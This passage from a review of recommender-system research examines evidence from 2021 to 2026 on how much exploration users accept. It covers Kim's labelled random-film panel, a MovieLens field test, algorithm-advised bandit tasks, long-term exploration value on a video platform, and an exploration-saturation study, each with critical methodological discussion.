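Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Loop*, came closer to testing exploration itself, on the YouTube Music home page. They used a model that estimates its own uncertainty about each item, and either promoted the uncertain items or gave them more weight in training. Of the methods they compared, these produced the largest gains for new releases but measurably reduced engagement or diversity. Each test ran for two weeks on millions of daily visitors, so it could detect losses far too small to detect in groups of 100.

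## Later evidence on how much exploration people accept, 2021 to 2026

Kihwan Kim ran the closest later test of the 2018 result. In *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Kim compared mix-in exploration with an interface that put the random films in a separate panel labelled "Random movies".

### Labelling the random films

Kim recruited 117 people through Mechanical Turk and kept 94 for the analysis. Each participant used both interfaces, in random order, to choose a film to watch from separate sets of 1,027 fairly well-known films. Both interfaces had a shortlist, used to personalise recommendations. The mix-in version had two panels of recommendations in which 40% of the films were random, the same share as two slots out of five in the 2018 study. The labelled version had one panel of genuine recommendations and one of random films.

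| Average per person | Labelled | Mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with random films | 1.71 | 0.97 |
| Interactions with recommended films | 3.88 | 3.78 |
| Overall satisfaction with the system (0 to 4) | 3.30 | 3.01 |
| Agreement that the system can be trusted (0 to 4) | 3.17 | 2.94 |
| Agreement that recommendations matched interests (0 to 4) | 3.06 | 2.86 |
| Would watch the chosen film (0 to 4) | 3.65 | 3.60 |

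The differences in satisfaction, trust and interactions with random films were statistically significant, but the other three were not. An interaction meant opening a plot summary, shortlisting a film or making it the final choice. About a quarter of people chose a random film when they had the labelled panel, compared with about one in nine when the random films were mixed in. One participant sometimes wanted a film outside their usual genre and liked being able to "quickly browse the random movies".

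Kim calls the mix-in approach deceptive because the system disguises exploratory items as recommendations to get feedback on them. This criticism is strongest when the items are random films. The heading "Recommendations" implies that the system picked every film for the user, but two in five were random. The criticism is weaker when the exploratory item is a plausible guess, since every recommendation is somewhat uncertain. Kim didn't tell participants about the hidden films and then ask whether they felt misled, so the experiment doesn't show how much people object to the practice.

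It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the label. Moving the random films to their own panel removed them from the recommendations panel, which several survey questions were specifically about. People may have been happier because the films in that panel suited them better. A third interface that kept the random films in their own panel but gave it a neutral title could separate the two explanations.

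The labelled version probably also showed more random films. If the panels were the same size, random films made up half of the display instead of 40%. Allowing for this cuts the advantage in interactions from 76% to about 41%.

Kim excluded people for much the same reasons as the study of hovering and clicking did, including a low rating of their final choice. Every remaining rating of the chosen film was therefore a 3 or a 4, so the near-tie on that question is not very informative. Kim also tested sixteen survey questions separately, and only the difference in novelty would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

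Some users noticed the hidden randomness. One wrote that the mixed-in recommendations "looked like random", and another complained of "very random movie genres". Kim nevertheless concludes that the mix-in panels deceived users, because ratings of how well the recommendations matched their interests did not differ significantly. But those ratings were 0.2 points lower with the mix-in panels, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference that small. People who had used the labelled version first may also have been watching for random films.

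Either explanation of Kim's result counts against mixing in random films at 40%. If the label made people happier, services should use one. If cleaner recommendations made them happier, then a level of exploration that seemed harmless in 2018 makes people less happy, and the earlier study may have been too small to detect the effect.

A labelled panel, though, gets feedback mainly from people who want to look at random films, so a service would learn more about its adventurous users than about the rest.

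Sun and colleagues tested a milder kind of labelled panel for longer in a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film site. The films in this panel were still personalised rather than random. The researchers added the panel, called "Broad Recommendations", to the home page for six weeks and gave some users a slider to control how varied its films were. The 1,859 participants included a control group.

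Among people whose past ratings covered a narrow range of films, those with the slider logged in 8.3 times a month, compared with 5.7 in the control group. Among people with broader tastes, those with the slider added 0.69 films to their wishlists per visit, compared with 1.03 in the control group. The team made many comparisons and few were significant, so this is only a hint that a broader selection helps some people and hinders others.

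### Whether people follow an exploring algorithm's advice

Films are a forgiving test because a random film can't be called objectively the wrong suggestion. Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would follow advice to explore in a task where it could be as good as advice to exploit. The figures below come from the same team's earlier working paper, *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022).

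The experiment was a multi-armed bandit with ten boxes. Each box gave a different number of points on average, with random variation from one opening to the next. The 587 people in the analysis played three rounds of 70 choices alone, then three more either alone or with an algorithm that highlighted a box before each choice. They earned more money if they collected more points.

The algorithm recommended the box with the highest score, calculated as:

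score = estimated average + weight × uncertainty

Suppose someone has opened box A three times and the algorithm estimates its average at 58, with an uncertainty of 5. Nobody has opened box B, so its estimate is still the starting value of 50, with an uncertainty of 10. With a weight of 0.4 on uncertainty, A scores 60 and B scores 54, so the algorithm recommends A. With a weight of 3.3, A scores 74.5 and B scores 83, so it recommends B. In simulations without human players, the algorithm earned about 61 points per choice with either weight, and 62 with a weight of 1.4.

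| Advice | Weight on uncertainty | Choices matching the advice, out of 70 | Average points per choice | Perceived helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.9 | – |
| Exploiting | 0.4 | 57.2 | 60.4 | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 1.4 | 54.2 | 60.8 | 0.65 |
| Exploring | 3.3 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 0.45 |

People readily accepted some exploration. Their choices matched the balanced advice almost as often as the exploiting advice, with no significant difference, but matched the exploring advice only half the time. This resembles the 2018 pattern of little change followed by a steep fall, although three data points are too few to show where the fall begins.

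A person may choose the recommended box without following the advice, because someone who has found a good box will keep opening it and an exploiting algorithm will keep recommending it. Bao and colleagues therefore estimated each person's habits from the rounds without advice, then calculated how much more attractive a box became when the algorithm recommended it. People were most inclined to follow algorithms that explored less than they did. They showed no preference for algorithms that explored as much as they did.

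The team suggests that people take consistency as a sign of competence, so an algorithm that keeps changing which box it recommends seems to them to be guessing. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

Ignoring an exploring algorithm can also make its advice seem stranger. Its uncertainty about a box stays high until somebody opens it, so it may keep recommending that box. But this can't fully explain people's reluctance to follow the exploring advice, because Danwitz and colleagues report that people were reluctant whether or not they had ignored the previous recommendation.

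They also report that people benefited from the exploring algorithm's advice. The working paper's evidence for this is weak, because the gain of 1.1 points over having no advice was not significant (p = 0.074). The exploring advice also did not make people switch boxes significantly more often than they did alone. The exploiting advice reduced switching from 22 times per round to 15, so an algorithm can narrow people's behaviour more easily than broaden it.

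Unlike this task, a recommender shows several items at once, so a user can skip an exploratory film and still accept the one beside it. In the task, each piece of advice suggested a single box, and following it meant giving up the other nine for that turn.

### Benefits that ordinary tests miss

Even if users dislike exploration at first, they may gain from it later. Companies usually run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a service and compare how they behave, but these tests measure later gains poorly. *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, by researchers at Google, explains why on a video platform. Both groups draw on the same collection of videos, so if exploration in one group uncovers a good new video, the system can recommend it to the other group too. Both groups then benefit, but only the exploring group has been shown the new videos that turned out to be poor.

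To solve this, the researchers split the videos as well as the users, so that one group's discoveries could not benefit the other. They ran the test on a short-video platform with billions of users. One version reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos, and the other did not.

To see whether this produced lasting successes, the team counted only the positive interactions a video earned after its extra exposure ended. With exploration, 58.5% more videos earned over 1,000 of these interactions within a week. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the higher thresholds of 10,000, one million and ten million.

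The evidence that a larger pool of successful videos makes users happier is less direct. In the tests, hiding part of the pool reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the paper infers that enlarging the pool would increase it. That may be right, but hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, and losing those could matter more than gaining new discoveries. The paper also warns that the benefit may level off as the pool grows.

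Another of its experiments more directly tests the value of learning from exploration. The team trained one model on data from users who had been shown exploratory videos and another on data from users who had not. They then used both models to make recommendations without further exploration, so the users who received them did not have to see exploratory videos. The model trained on the exploration data led to higher user satisfaction, and its advantage grew over three months.

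Ordinary A/B tests can detect some benefits of exploration. In one that ran for six weeks, the team tried a ranking method that gave videos with uncertain appeal a better chance of appearing near the top. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and users interacted positively with 1.25% more topics. The platform predicted satisfaction from survey responses instead of asking every user. None of these experiments compared several levels of exploration, so they show that exploration can be worthwhile but not how much of it people will accept.

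### When interaction hides dissatisfaction

Most of these studies treat interaction as a positive sign, but users may regret the time they spent on an item. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, use "tolerance" to mean spending time on something that turns out to be unwanted. This differs from accepting exploration, and the items in their study were ordinary recommendations.

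The team surveyed users of a Chinese website for software developers and received 2,879 valid responses. 59% said they felt frustrated or annoyed, or felt their time had been wasted, when they spent a long time on a recommendation and then lost interest. 70% said they would stop using the platform if this kept happening. People often say they would leave a service and then stay, so the 70% figure is better read as a measure of annoyance than as a forecast.

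Zou and colleagues also looked at records from the shopping platform Taobao. People who clicked on many products in one week without saving or buying them were more likely to click on fewer products the next week. This would happen even if fruitless clicks did no harm, because someone who clicks more than usual in one week will tend to have more fruitless clicks that week and return to a more normal level the next.

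Their experiments on Youku, a Chinese video service, are better evidence. The service's ranking model had treated every click as a sign of interest. In two tests, the team instead treated a click as negative feedback if the user watched a smaller share of the video than they usually did. In two others, the team treated such clicks as weak positive feedback. Each test had 80,000 users in the experimental group and lasted a week.

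In the four tests, the share of users who returned the next day rose by an average of 0.15% to 0.67%, while time spent on the service fell by more than 1% in three of them. The daily results varied too much for any one test to be convincing alone, though all four showed a gain. If the effect is real, the new model removed some viewing time that people were happy to do without.

Exploration is especially prone to this problem because people know less about unfamiliar items and may have to open them to judge them. A system that counts each opening as a success would then show more items like the ones that wasted their time. In Kim's experiment, opening plot summaries accounted for only about a fifth of the extra interactions with random films. Most of the rest came from adding films to the shortlist, which is a clearer sign of interest.

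### Whether new users reach their limit sooner

The studies so far mostly report averages, but a service also needs to know whose recommendations to experiment with. Ayiku and colleagues, in a paper from April 2026, tried to find the point at which each user stops benefiting from more exploration. They call this point exploration saturation. If U(x) is the average benefit to a user at exploration level x, the user has reached saturation when:

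U′(x) ≤ 0

A user is saturated when a little more exploration brings no further benefit. This includes users whose benefit has only leveled off, so a saturated user is not necessarily unhappy. The definition is therefore easier to meet than the criterion in the 2018 study, which tested for a level of exploration that made people's experience worse.

The team used two old public datasets, one with a million film ratings from 6,040 people and one with 19 million music-listening records from 1,000 people. They ran four standard recommendation models on both and measured exploration by how evenly each recommendation list was spread across types of content. They measured benefit mainly by whether the list contained the item the person later chose.

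The results varied by model and dataset. With one common model, the benefit fell steadily as the music lists became more varied. For films, the curves were mostly flat. People with short histories tended to reach saturation earlier, but the paper shows this gap only in a chart.

This evidence is correlational. The study compared lists that happened to be more or less varied, and measured how well they predicted choices that people had already made. The models generated the lists after those choices, so the users never saw them and could not have been annoyed by them. The researchers did not deliberately vary exploration for any user or ask users about their experience.

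The gap in tolerance between people with short and long histories could arise by chance. The team divided each person's records into levels of exploration and marked saturation at the first level where the benefit failed to rise. Suppose exploration makes no difference to anyone, and every list has a 10% chance of containing the person's next choice. Someone with only two records at each level will usually have no successes at either of the first two levels, so their benefit will not rise. The method would mark them as saturated at the first comparison about 84% of the time, compared with about 57% for someone with fifty records at each level. The person with the shorter history would seem less tolerant even though both respond identically.

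It is still plausible that new users have less patience, since they have not yet seen the service make good recommendations. But everyone in the 2018 study was new to its made-up service, and one or two random films did not detectably lower their opinion of it.
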